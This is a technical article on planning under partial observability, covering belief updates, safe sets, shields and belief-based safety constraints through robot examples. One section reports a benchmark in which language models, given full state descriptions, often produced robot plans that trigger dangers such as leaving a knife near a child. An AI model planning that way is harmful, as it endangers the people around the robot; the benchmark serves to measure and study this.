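# Dangerous Actions, Dangerous Beliefs and Safe Action Sets in Planning under Partial Observability

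## Planning when the state is hidden

Planning under partial observability is the part of artificial intelligence and robotics that deals with agents that must act without seeing the true state of the world. A mobile robot has noisy sensors and wheels that slip, so it never knows exactly where it is. It has only a belief, which is how likely each position is given what it has done and sensed so far. If some positions are dangerous, the robot cannot check whether an action is safe in the true state, so it has to judge the action using its belief. Roughly, a *dangerous action* is one that the planner's look-ahead links to a future belief that is not safe enough, and the *safe action set* contains the actions that remain after the planner removes the dangerous ones.

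The belief-based definitions come from Andrey Zhitnikov and Vadim Indelman of the Technion, who studied which actions an agent may leave in its plan when it can test only a probability distribution for safety. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) first wrote safety as a condition on the agent's future beliefs. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2025) turned that condition into a rule for which actions stay in the search.

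### The model

The usual model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research to artificial intelligence, using the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and a single best guess with an error margin cannot express that uncertainty.

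A POMDP is a tuple $\langle X, A, Z, T, O, R, \gamma, b_0 \rangle$:

- $X$, $A$ and $Z$ are the sets of states, actions and observations.
- $T(x, a, x') = P(x' \mid x, a)$ is the transition model, the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ leads to state $x'$.
- $O(z, x') = P(z \mid x')$ is the observation model, the probability that the sensors return $z$ when the new state is $x'$.
- $R(x, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $x$.
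- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.
- $b_0$ is the initial belief.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there.

The *history* at time $t$ is everything the agent has to go on: $h_t = \{b_0, a_0, z_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, z_t\}$. An agent that ignored it and reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. But histories grow without limit, and the agent does not need to keep them. It can keep its *belief*, the probability distribution over states given the history:

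$$b_t(x) = P(x_t = x \mid h_t).$$

The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that an agent that has computed it correctly cannot improve its estimate of the current state by consulting the record of past actions and observations.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent has to take account of how unsure it is, and so should not simply act as if the most probable state were true. A lost robot, for example, may do better to look for a landmark than to head for the goal. In the model, every action both changes the world and yields some information about it, so there is no separate category for moves that gather information.

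A *policy* $\pi$ maps each belief to an action. (It can also map a belief to a probability distribution over actions, which matters for some search methods.) Its *value* from belief $b_0$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect over the next $L$ steps if it follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(b_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t \rho(b_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, b_0, \pi\right], \qquad \rho(b, a) = \sum_x b(x) R(x, a).$$

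The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(b, a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy recommends, and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(b, a) = \rho(b, a) + \gamma \sum_z P(z \mid b, a)\, V^{\pi}(b'),$$

where $b'$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $z$. Choosing well means choosing the action with the highest action value under the best available future policy.

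These formulas treat the belief as the state of a fully observable decision process. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this does not reward the agent for merely believing that it is in a good state, as it might seem to, because the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so the belief gives the true probabilities of the states. This argument holds only if the model is correct, and any safety test on beliefs depends on the same assumption.

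Zhitnikov and Indelman drop the requirement that $\rho$ be an average over states. Their reward can be any function of the beliefs before and after a step, such as how much the agent has learned, and so can their measure of safety.

### From one belief to the next

The agent updates its belief in two steps, and the definitions of danger depend on keeping them apart. First it works out where the action may have taken it. The result is the *propagated belief*, with a minus sign to mark that the observation has not yet come:

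$$b'^{-}(x') = \sum_x T(x, a, x')\, b(x).$$

Then it receives an observation $z$ and reweights each state by how well that state accounts for it. This gives the *posterior belief*:

$$b'(x') = \frac{O(z, x')\, b'^{-}(x')}{P(z \mid b, a)}, \qquad P(z \mid b, a) = \sum_{x'} O(z, x')\, b'^{-}(x').$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. With continuous states, integrals replace the sums.

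A four-cell corridor example from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates both steps. The third cell is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival; the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east, the propagated belief over the four cells is (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300), so before looking it assigns probability 1/3 to being at the goal. It then looks and does not see the goal, so the third entry becomes zero and the others are rescaled to sum to 1, which gives the posterior (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the posterior is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736).

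If the agent had seen the goal after the first move, the posterior would have put all the probability on cell 3. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, is the propagated belief. In general, the propagated belief is the weighted average of the posteriors that could follow it. An agent can compute this average before it moves, but it cannot know which posterior it will get. The average can give a dangerous state a low probability even when one of the possible posteriors gives it a high one.

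### A robot and a danger strip

A small invented case is enough to compare the various definitions of danger. A robot stands on safe ground, and knows that it does. It wants to get to the other side of a yard that contains a strip where it could come to harm. It has three actions:

| Action | Probability of ending in the strip | Probability of ending outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short path | 0.10 | 0.90 |
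| Take the long path | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 |

After the action, a sensor reports either "bump" or nothing. It reports "bump" with probability 0.8 inside the strip and 0.1 outside it.

The strip is the set of unsafe states, or *failure set*. Since the robot is sure of where it starts, the first column of numbers also gives the strip's probability under the robot's propagated belief after each action. The posterior also depends on the sensor reading.

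### Particles and the belief tree

In a real yard, the robot's position and heading are continuous, and the update formulas seldom have an exact solution. If every distribution is Gaussian and the dynamics are close to linear, a Kalman filter can track the belief as a mean and a covariance. For beliefs of arbitrary shape, planners commonly use *particle beliefs*, which represent the distribution with a few dozen to a few thousand particles. Each particle is one complete guess at the state.

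The particle filter uses the same two-step update. It first moves each particle according to the transition model, with fresh random noise for each, and the moved particles make up the propagated belief. It then weights each particle by the probability of the observation from that particle's position, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. During planning there is no real observation yet, so the planner simulates one. It picks a moved particle at random, treats it as the true state, and draws an observation from the sensor model at that state.

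Expectations become plain averages over particles, as in the reward estimate that Zhitnikov and Indelman use, and the probability of being in the strip becomes the fraction of particles that lie in it. This is convenient but introduces error, especially for rare dangers. On the long path, where the true probability is 0.02, a set of 50 independent particles will have none in the strip about 36% of the time ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$), and the robot will then estimate the danger as exactly zero.

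To plan several steps ahead, the agent lays out its possible futures as a *belief tree*. The root is its current belief. Each possible action leads from the root to a propagated belief, and each possible observation leads from there to a posterior belief, where the agent chooses an action again. A policy picks one action at each posterior belief but must cover every observation, because the agent chooses its actions but not its observations. Khonji and Khalifa (2023), in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions*, draw the same structure as an "And-Or tree" of histories, some ending with an action and others with an observation.

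Such trees grow fast. If the yard robot had three actions and two possible sensor reports at every step, its tree would have 6 branches to posterior beliefs after one step, 36 after two and about 60 million after ten. With continuous observations, it would have infinitely many after just one step. Planners therefore sample the branches. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, grows the tree one simulated future at a time and mostly simulates the actions that look best so far. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan, receives a real observation, updates its belief and plans again. It therefore judges danger using two approximations, with particles representing each belief and a sample of beliefs representing all those that might arise.

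### Why a constraint and not a penalty

Nothing so far keeps the robot out of the strip. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward whenever it ends up there and let the planner maximise as before. Suppose that the long path is worth 15 more than waiting and the short path 25 more. With the penalty included, the expected values are

$$\text{short: } 25 - 0.10\,C, \qquad \text{long: } 15 - 0.02\,C, \qquad \text{wait: } 0.$$

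At $C = 100$ the robot takes the short path (15 against 13 for the long path). It takes the long path only when $C$ is between 125 and 750. At $C = 1000$ it waits, and since nothing changes while it waits, it waits forever. Suppose the designer sets $C = 200$ and someone later doubles the value of the deliveries. The robot then takes the short path (30 against 26), although the strip is as dangerous as before. For any finite penalty, a large enough reward makes the robot take the short path.

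Planning researchers had the same trouble with larger problems. In *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, Undurti and How (2010) planned for a team of human and robot first responders in a city and found that large penalties did not lead to good solutions even in a relatively simple problem. Khonji and Khalifa cite that work for the observation that penalties can make an agent take far too much risk or far too little. They add that tuning penalties by hand burdens the designer, who can hardly test every situation the agent may face.

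A constraint keeps risk separate from reward. The planner maximises reward only over policies that keep some measure of danger within a limit, and no reward makes up for exceeding it. The designer still has to choose the limit, just as they would have to choose a penalty weight, but the limit does not shift when the rewards do, and it has a meaning outside the model. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) point out in *ConstrainedZero* that industries such as aviation often write their safety requirements as a target probability of failure, which a designer can enter directly as the limit.

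Constraints also have drawbacks. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs* (2022) notes that problems with hard limits are often harder to solve than problems with a single combined reward. A strict enough limit can also rule out every action, and the yard robot avoids this only because it can wait. A constraint alone also doesn't distinguish between risks below the limit. If the robot may accept a 10% chance of ending in the strip, the constraint doesn't favor an action with a 2% chance over one with a 10% chance. A designer who cares about that difference can also keep a penalty in the reward, which would affect the choice among permitted actions without changing which actions are permitted.

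## Actions that are safe in every possible state

The strictest way to sort actions ignores probabilities. An action is safe only if none of its possible outcomes, however unlikely, can force the agent into failure later. This is easiest to define when the agent can see the state, so we assume for now that it can.

### The safe set for a visible state

The designer first chooses a *failure set* $F$, the states that the agent must never enter. The agent must also avoid some states outside $F$, because they leave it no sure way to stay out of $F$. For example, a robot might be on a floor beside an icy ramp that ends in a pit. From the floor, it can stay put or step onto the top of the ramp. From the top, it can try to back off, but it may slide to the middle instead. From the middle, every action may end in the pit. The failure set contains only the pit, but the robot must stay off the whole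 ramp to be sure of avoiding it.

A simple procedure finds all such states. Write $\text{post}(x, a)$ for the states that action $a$ can lead to from state $x$, which are those with $T(x, a, x') > 0$. Start with every state outside $F$, and keep deleting states that have no action sure to stay inside what is left:

$$K_0 = X \setminus F, \qquad K_{i+1} = \{x \in K_i : \text{post}(x, a) \subseteq K_i \text{ for some } a\}.$$

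On the ramp, the first round deletes the middle and the second deletes the top. The third deletes nothing, so the procedure stops with only the floor left.

With finitely many states, the deletions eventually stop, and the remaining states form the *safe set* $K$. From any state in $K$ the agent can avoid failure forever, because it always has an action that keeps it in $K$. No larger set has this property, because $K$ contains every set $C$ outside $F$ in which each state has an action that is sure to stay in $C$. No round can be the first to delete a state from such a set. $K is called a greatest fixed point because another round leaves it unchanged and it contains every other set that a round leaves unchanged.

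The safe actions at a state $x$ in $K$ are those whose every successor stays inside:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(x) = \{a : \text{post}(x, a) \subseteq K\}.$$

On the floor, the only safe action is to stay put. Stepping onto the top of the ramp does no harm in itself, but safety is no longer guaranteed afterwards.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses a slightly more general rule for visible states. Given a set of states in which the agent can remain, the rule allows any action that keeps the agent in the set with probability at least $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the rule above. With a lower $\gamma$, the agent may leave the set at some step, and small chances of leaving add up over many steps.

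### Danger labels on actions

A designer can also attach danger to actions directly. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, do this to test how safely language models plan for robots. They mark some actions as *danger actions* and give each one a *danger condition*, a statement about the state that is either true or false, and an increment $\delta_a$. Putting a knife on a table, for example, is a danger action whose condition is that a child is near the table. A *danger counter* $d$ changes whenever the plan takes a danger action while its condition holds:

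$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta_{a_i} & \text{if } a_i \text{ is a danger action and its condition holds in } x_{i-1}, \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A plan of $n$ steps is safe if it reaches its goal and its final danger count satisfies $d_n \le d_{\max}$. In the DESPITE benchmark, the count starts at zero and $d_{\max}$ is zero, so a single triggered danger makes a plan unsafe.

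Such a label covers only the immediate step. On the ramp, a designer might label every action taken from the middle but forget to label the step onto the top, which the deletion procedure catches automatically. The approaches can be combined, since a failure set may also contain state-action pairs. The designer adds the labelled pairs to it and then deletes states as before. The formalism also permits negative increments, for actions such as cleaning up a spill, so a plan could trigger a danger, undo it and still finish within the threshold, whereas the safe set does not allow even a brief visit to $F$.

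DESPITE contains 12,279 tasks, which Zhang and colleagues built from household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms and American emergency-department injury records. A language model turned this material into formal planning problems, a program checked that each problem had both a safe and an unsafe solution, and human reviewers rejected about a third of those that passed. The model under test receives the starting state, the goal, the available actions and facts such as "a child is near the table". It doesn't receive the danger conditions, so it has to work out that the knife belongs in the drawer. A deterministic checker then runs the model's plan.

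The main results cover 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, producing a workable plan on 99.6% of tasks, but its plan was dangerous on about 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting produced a workable plan on 99.5% and was the safest model overall, but nearly one in five of its workable plans still triggered a danger. It planned safely on 86.9% of tasks with physical dangers, but only 63.5% of tasks with dangers such as breaches of privacy or etiquette.

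To separate planning skill from caution, Zhang and colleagues also ran the broken plans, repairing the state before each step so the action could run, and checked whether they would have triggered a danger. They call the share of plans that would not *safety intention*. Across 18 open-source models, with each tenfold increase in size, the share of workable plans rose by 26.8 percentage points, while safety intention rose by only 4.5. The share of tasks a model completed safely was close to the product of these two rates. Larger open-source models therefore completed more tasks safely mostly because more of their plans worked.

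These figures need some care because Zhang and colleagues chose the harder tasks for their difficulty, they ran the proprietary models in November 2025, and the danger labels began as a language model's suggestions. The result is still informative here because nothing in these tasks is hidden or random. The models were given a complete description of the state and of what each action does, and many of their plans were still dangerous. A safe action set computed from a failure set avoids that mistake, provided that someone has written down the failure set.

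### From states to belief supports

Now take away the agent's view of the state. It can no longer look up $A_{\text{safe}}(x)$, because it does not know $x$. It does know which states it could be in. These form the *support* of its belief,

$$\text{supp}(b) = \{x : b(x) > 0\}.$$

An agent that must be certain of avoiding failure needs to know only the support of its belief. Suppose a policy starting from belief $b$ enters the failure set with probability zero. Its probability of failure must then be zero from each state in the support, since a positive chance of failure from any one of them would give a positive chance overall. The policy therefore remains safe however the belief weights those states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) gives the theorem that beliefs with the same support are either all safe in this sense or all unsafe.

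The agent can also update the support without any probabilities. If it could be in any state of the set $B$, takes action $a$ and observes $z$, its new support is

$$B' = \{x' : O(z, x') > 0 \text{ and } T(x, a, x') > 0 \text{ for some } x \in B\}.$$

Computing the support requires only the possible transitions and sensor readings. In the four-cell corridor of the previous section, the agent always recognises the goal cell, so failing to see the goal removes that cell from the support. In the yard, "bump" and silence are both possible inside and outside the strip, so neither reading removes anything from the support.

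The deletion procedure also works with supports in place of states. It starts with the set of all supports that contain no failure state. It then repeatedly deletes any support where each available action has some possible observation that leads to a support outside the set. The test gives the same result whether the agent checks for failure states before or after the observation, because any failure state the action can reach must produce some observation, and the support for that observation will contain it.

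The set of actions that are safe in every possible state can be much smaller than the set that would be safe if the agent could see its state. Suppose a robot stands on one of two crumbling ledges and cannot tell which. On the left ledge it must step right, on the right ledge it must step left, and staying put is fatal on both. The robot could survive on either ledge if it knew where it was, but no single action is safe on both. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, prove that if a support is safe, so is every subset of it, which means that ruling out possible states cannot make a safe support unsafe.

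The number of possible supports is a problem because each additional state roughly doubles it: $n$ states have $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets. A 6-by-6 grid has 36 cells and up to about 69 billion supports. Good sensors greatly reduce this number. If they always identify the cell exactly, there are only 36 supports, and if they narrow it down to a few cells, only sets of cells that look alike can occur. But Junges and colleagues note that deciding whether an agent can be sure of reaching a goal safely from a given support is EXPTIME-complete, which means that every algorithm for it needs exponential time on some problems.

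The method gets around this by building up the safe region in steps. A logic solver searches for a simple policy that is sure to succeed from some supports. The method then treats those supports as solved, so the next policy only has to reach one of them, and repeats the search until the solver finds nothing new. It may miss some safe supports because their policies need more memory than the search allows. The agent then has fewer actions available, but every action it keeps is still safe.

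### Shields

A *shield* is a component that blocks actions which violate a formal safety specification. The specification usually requires more than avoiding failure, since a robot can often avoid failure by never moving. The shields of Junges and colleagues enforce an *almost-sure reach-avoid* goal, which requires the agent to enter the failure set with probability zero and reach a set of goal states with probability one. The supports from which some policy achieves both form a *winning region* $W$. At each support $B$ in $W$, the shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is also in $W$.

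To avoid bad states, the agent only needs to always have an action that stays in the region. To keep the goal reachable, every support in the region also needs a path to the goal that never leaves the region. The shield preserves such a path but cannot make the agent follow it. Junges and colleagues guarantee that the agent reaches the goal if it keeps trying every allowed action in each support it keeps returning to, as an agent that picks actions at random would.

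*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds such a shield to POMCP, a widely used planner that combines particle beliefs with Monte Carlo tree search. In one example, a robot crosses a 6-by-6 grid. Each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. Reaching the flag earns 1,000 points and hitting an obstacle loses only 5, so the penalty does little to make the planner avoid obstacles. In one run without the shield, the robot moves east along the top row and hits the obstacle in the fifth cell. With the shield, when the robot could be in the second or third cell, moving east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth, so the shield blocks the move.

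The shield can be applied in two ways. In the first, the planner removes blocked actions at the root of the tree before searching. In the second, it also checks every action in its simulations and cuts off the branch if the simulated support leaves the winning region. In tests, the second way generally earned more reward. A planner that checks only the root still estimates an action's value from simulated futures in which the robot later takes blocked actions.

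They also tried two ways of computing the winning region. One treats the whole problem at once and exceeded the one-hour time limit on three of the nine test problems. The other, the *factored* method, splits the problem into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and works backwards from the goal. It solves the room with the flag first. A doorway from a neighbouring room then counts as a goal for that room if it leads into the part already solved. This method handled a problem with 1.2 million states, but it leaves the agent less freedom. In one of their examples, the safe way out of a cell in the second room leads back through the first, and the factored method wrongly treats that cell as having no safe way to the goal.

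Sheng and colleagues averaged results over ten runs of each method on each problem. No shielded planner that had a winning region visited an unsafe state in these runs. The table compares the unshielded planner with the factored shield that checks every simulated action.

| Problem | States | Unsafe visits, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with obstacles, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.0 | 978.9 | 968.7 |
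| Rover that must refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199.0 | 933.6 |
| Rock sampling, 8 × 8 with 4 rocks | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013.3 | 1,091.5 |
| Rock sampling, 9 × 9 with 6 rocks | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008.0 | 540.4 |

The shield reduced the return by about 1% on the obstacle grid and by nearly half on the largest problem. It greatly improved the rover's return, apparently because it kept the planner out of futures in which the rover runs out of fuel.

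The proof concerns the true support, but the planner checks only its particles. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the particles may miss unsafe states, and rely on having enough of them (they start with 10,000). Missing states make the support too small, and a smaller support is more likely to pass the safety check, so the planner may allow an unsafe action. The zeros don't rule this out, because ten runs would probably not reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand.

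The same kind of shield can protect an agent that is still learning how to act. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) addresses reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error and, without a shield, would have to enter unsafe states to learn that they are bad. The agent only needs to know in advance which transitions and readings are possible, so it can have a shield before it has learned any probabilities.

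The method splits the problem into parts, as Sheng and colleagues do. Each part has its own local shield and includes the states just beyond its border, where the local model stops. If the agent could be in either of two parts, each local shield receives the possible states in its part and returns the actions it allows. The agent may take only the actions that all the local shields allow.

Carr and colleagues prove that no sequence of actions allowed in this way ever enters the failure set, but this does not guarantee that an allowed action always remains. Two local shields could each allow only one action, and a different one, as with the two ledges. A border state could also look safe from one side but be a dead end on the other. In either case, the agent has not violated the specification but has no allowed action left. The factored method of Sheng and colleagues guards against dead ends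 at the border by accepting a doorway only after it has solved the room beyond.

The tests used four grid problems: avoiding traps, managing fuel, escaping a faster robot and intercepting a robot. Agents without a shield violated the safety requirement an average of 3,153 times during learning and 1,023 times afterwards, while agents with either a single shield for the whole problem or a combination of local shields never violated it. After learning, 95% of shielded runs succeeded, against 40% of unshielded ones. During learning, the single shield had a higher success rate than the local ones (90% against 75%), which suggests that splitting the problem makes it harder to find the way to the goal.

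Splitting also cut the time to compute the shield for a trap grid with 257 states from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. The single shield succeeded on problems of up to about 10,400 states, and the largest problem with a stated size that needed local shields had about 49,200, roughly five times as many. The size of one still larger problem is unknown because Carr and colleagues could not build its full model. The published sizes therefore do not support the abstract's claim that the method keeps agents safe in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than comparable approaches can handle.

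All these shields rely on a correct list of possible transitions. In a yard with people in it, that list depends on where the people will go, so *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) computes the winning regions from learned predictions of their movements.

### The yard robot waits

For the robot in the yard, the failure set is the danger strip. The robot knows where it stands, so its support contains one state. After the short path, the support contains the strip and the far side. After the long path it contains exactly the same two. Both supports include a failure state, so both paths are out, and the safe action set is

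$$A_{\text{safe}} = \{\text{wait}\}.$$

The long path is five times less likely than the short one to end in the strip, but this makes no difference, and it wouldn't even if the probability were one in a billion. A better sensor wouldn't help either, since it gives a reading only after the robot has moved.

Waiting forever satisfies the specification only if the robot is allowed never to reach the other side. If the robot must reach it, no policy does so with probability one while entering the strip with probability zero, so the starting position is not in the winning region and there is no reach-avoid shield to apply.

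There is a good argument for refusing even a small risk. If each crossing carries a risk of 0.02, a robot that makes fifty independent crossings has about a 64% chance of ending up in the strip at least once, whereas a risk of zero stays zero however long the robot works. The guarantee also does not depend on estimates of how often wheels slip, which are hard to get right for rare events. Where a safe route exists, the guarantee may reduce performance only slightly, as on the obstacle grid of Sheng and colleagues. If the designer cannot accept a single failure, refusing to cross is correct, and the yard needs a fence to make crossing safe.

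However, this argument holds only if the outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability really are impossible. Many models of motion use Gaussian noise, which gives every position some probability. Under such a model, the support includes the strip after any move, and possibly after waiting too, which would leave the safe set empty. To get a useful answer, the designer has to cut off the tails of the distribution and treat the outcomes in them as impossible. Cutting a one-dimensional Gaussian at four standard deviations discards about six outcomes in 100,000. This may well be reasonable, but it means accepting a small probability of failure, and people are unlikely to look for that decision in the noise model.

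A more serious objection is that the agent cannot use evidence that falls short of certainty. Suppose instead that the robot moves reliably but does not know whether the strip lies across the left path or the right one. At first it sensibly rules out both paths. If its sensor never errs, one reading shows which path is clear, and the robot can cross. But if the sensor errs once in a thousand readings, the support still contains both possibilities even after a hundred readings that all put the strip on the left. By any ordinary standard the robot then knows where the strip is, but it goes on waiting because a reading removes a state from the support only if it rules that state out completely.

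A machine that relies on a neural network to perceive its surroundings is in a similar situation, since the network can occasionally misread almost anything. Scarbro and Mangal study that case, with an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi as one example. They accept that the support-based shield is sound but find that it may be too conservative to be usable. Their own shield keeps the safe set for visible states and restores the probabilities to the belief. It allows an action if it is safe in the true state with at least a chosen probability.

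## Dangerous beliefs

For a robot to act on strong but imperfect evidence, its safety test has to use the probabilities in its belief and not only the support. Zhitnikov and Indelman build such a test from a score and a threshold. The *safety score* $\varphi$ is a function that takes a belief and returns a number, higher for safer beliefs. (They call it a payoff operator, because it should be large, unlike a cost.) The threshold $\delta$ is the lowest acceptable score. A belief $b$ is *dangerous* if $\varphi(b) < \delta$, and all other beliefs form the *safe belief set*:

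$$\Phi^{\delta} = \{b : \varphi(b) \ge \delta\}.$$

The simplest score is the probability that the state lies outside the failure set $F$:

$$\varphi(b) = P(x \notin F \mid b) = \sum_{x \notin F} b(x).$$

For a particle belief, this is the fraction of particles outside $F$. If the failure set changes over time, for instance because an obstacle moves, the score uses the set that applies at that step.

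With $\delta = 1$, a belief passes only if it gives $F$ zero probability, which is the support-based test of the previous section. That test left the robot waiting between the left and right paths because its sensor errs once in a thousand readings. A slightly lower threshold lets the robot move. If the strip is initially equally likely to lie across either path, a single reading that puts it on the left makes the right path clear with probability 0.999, so if the robot then steps onto the right path, its belief before any further reading passes at $\delta = 0.99$.

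The score can also measure things other than safety. In their 2022 paper, Zhitnikov and Indelman consider the probability of having reached a goal and the amount of information gained in a step, which could help a robot decide when to stop exploring. They add up the information scores along a sequence of beliefs and test the total, but they test the safety of each belief separately, because in a total very safe beliefs could make up for a dangerous one. For example, three beliefs that score 1, 1 and 0.4 have the same total as three that score 0.8 each.

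### An earlier version: the kitchen robot

Sorting beliefs into safe and unsafe ones is an older idea. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) calls a belief safe if it gives the unsafe states a total probability below a small limit, and a goal belief if it gives the goal states a total probability above another limit. A policy is valid if, whatever the robot observes, it reaches a goal belief within a fixed number of steps and passes only through safe beliefs on the way.

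In the paper's example, a robot is about to take a cup from a storage area. It can use its left or right hand, and either hand has a 10% chance of hitting the storage, which counts as unsafe. The robot ends up holding the cup with probability 0.90 if it uses its left hand and 0.85 if it uses its right. The designer requires the probability of holding the cup to be above 0.8 and the probability of a collision to be below 0.2. After the attempt, an imperfect sensor reports whether there is a cup in the hand.

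Before the sensor reports, both hands meet the requirement. But if the robot uses its left hand and the sensor reports no cup, the robot's belief assigns probability 0.28 to a collision and 0.72 to holding the cup, which violates both parts of the requirement. The right hand meets the requirement whatever the sensor reports, so a valid policy must use it. A reward-maximising planner with reward $R$ for the cup and penalty $P$ for a collision would instead choose the left hand, because $0.90R - 0.10P$ is greater than $0.85R - 0.10P$ for every positive $R$. Limiting the average collision risk to 0.2 would not rule out the left hand, since both hands are within that limit.

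Wang and colleagues conclude that their formulation gives a better guarantee of safety, especially where a violation does irreversible damage. The example supports a narrower claim. The robot is exactly as likely to hit the storage with its right hand as with its left, so the expected damage is the same, but with the right hand it never ends up with a belief that fails the requirement. That is valuable if the robot, or someone supervising it, has to use the belief to decide what to do next. If only the collision matters, the left hand is just as safe and more likely to get the cup.

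To find a valid policy, the method uses a logic solver to look for one sequence of actions and observations that meets the requirement. It then tries to find a valid continuation for every other observation that could have occurred. If it fails, it blocks that sequence and the solver looks for another. In a simulated kitchen of 24 cells, with a limit of 20 steps, there were roughly $10^{21}$ possible sequences, and the method checked about 120 in the largest test. Computing time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles. The method also requires a finite list of states and observations, whereas Zhitnikov and Indelman's definition applies to continuous ones too.

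### The yard robot's beliefs

The robot in the yard can compute the same kind of probabilities. After the short path, its propagated belief scores 0.90, and the overall probability of a "bump" reading, which has probability 0.8 in the strip and 0.1 elsewhere, is

$$0.10 \times 0.8 + 0.90 \times 0.1 = 0.17,$$

and the score of the posterior belief after a bump is

$$\varphi(b') = \frac{0.90 \times 0.1}{0.17} \approx 0.53.$$

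Even then the robot is slightly more likely to be outside the strip than inside it, because false alarms on safe ground are about as common as real bumps. The table gives the scores for all three actions, with the probability of each reading in brackets.

| Action | Score before the reading | Score after "bump" | Score after no bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 0.90 | 0.53 (17%) | 0.976 (83%) |
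| Long path | 0.98 | 0.86 (11.4%) | 0.995 (88.6%) |
| Wait | 1 | 1 (10%) | 1 (90%) |

At $\delta = 0.85$, only the short path can lead to a dangerous belief, and only if the robot feels a bump. The long path narrowly meets this threshold, but at $\delta = 0.90$ it could also lead to a dangerous belief. At $\delta = 0.5$, none of the actions could.

### Why the planner tests both beliefs

At $\delta = 0.85$, a planner that tested only the propagated belief would find nothing wrong with the short path, since 0.90 is above the threshold. It has to test the posterior beliefs to find the one that scores 0.53. Zhitnikov and Indelman also test the propagated belief, even though the robot holds it only until its sensor responds, and they believe they are the first to test both.

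Their reason is that a planner considers only the observations it simulates. After the short path, each simulated reading has an 83% chance of being "no bump", so five independent readings would all be "no bump" about 39% of the time. With a continuous sensor, the planner can never simulate every possible reading. The propagated belief accounts for all of them because it is the average of the posteriors that could follow it. They prove a theorem that makes this property useful.

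**Theorem.** Let $\varphi(b)$ be the probability, under belief $b$, of being outside the failure set. If $\varphi$ is at least $\delta$ for every posterior belief that can follow a propagated belief, then it is also at least $\delta$ for the propagated belief.

*Proof.* Write $b'^{-}$ for the propagated belief and $b'_z$ for the posterior after observation $z$. The robot is outside $F$ with some probability after each possible observation, and by the law of total probability

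$$\varphi(b'^{-}) = \sum_z P(z \mid b, a)\, \varphi(b'_z).$$

The weights $P(z \mid b, a)$ are non-negative and add up to 1. An average of numbers that are all at least $\delta$ is itself at least $\delta$. ∎

With continuous observations, an integral replaces the sum.

The planner uses the contrapositive of the theorem. If the propagated belief scores below $\delta$, the planner can infer that at least one possible posterior does too, without finding that posterior. At $\delta = 0.95$, the short path's propagated score of 0.90 is too low, so the planner can detect the problem even if it has never simulated a bump.

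A safe propagated belief is therefore necessary but not sufficient for all the posteriors to be safe. On the short path at $\delta = 0.85$, for example, the average is 0.90, but one of the two posteriors scores 0.53. The planner must still test the posteriors it simulates. As it simulates more of them, their average score approaches the propagated score, so testing the propagated belief as well matters most when the planner has had little time and has tried only a few observations.

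The propagated score also limits how often dangerous posteriors can occur. By Markov's inequality, for any $\delta$ below 1,

$$P(\varphi(b') < \delta) \le \frac{1 - \varphi(b'^{-})}{1 - \delta}.$$

At $\delta = 0.85$ the bound is about 0.67 for the short path and 0.13 for the long one. The true values are 0.17 and 0, so the bound is loose here. The bound is more informative when the propagated score is very close to 1.

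### Better sensors and more dangerous beliefs

If every posterior must be safe, whether an action can lead to a dangerous belief depends on the sensor, even though the sensor affects only what the robot knows after the move, not where the move ends. Suppose the yard robot has a perfect sensor, which reports a bump exactly when the robot is in the strip. After a bump, its belief scores zero, so the long path can lead to a dangerous belief at any positive threshold, though the chance of ending in the strip is still 0.02. With a useless sensor, which reports a bump equally often everywhere, each posterior equals the propagated belief, and at $\delta = 0.85$ even the short path never leads to a dangerous belief.

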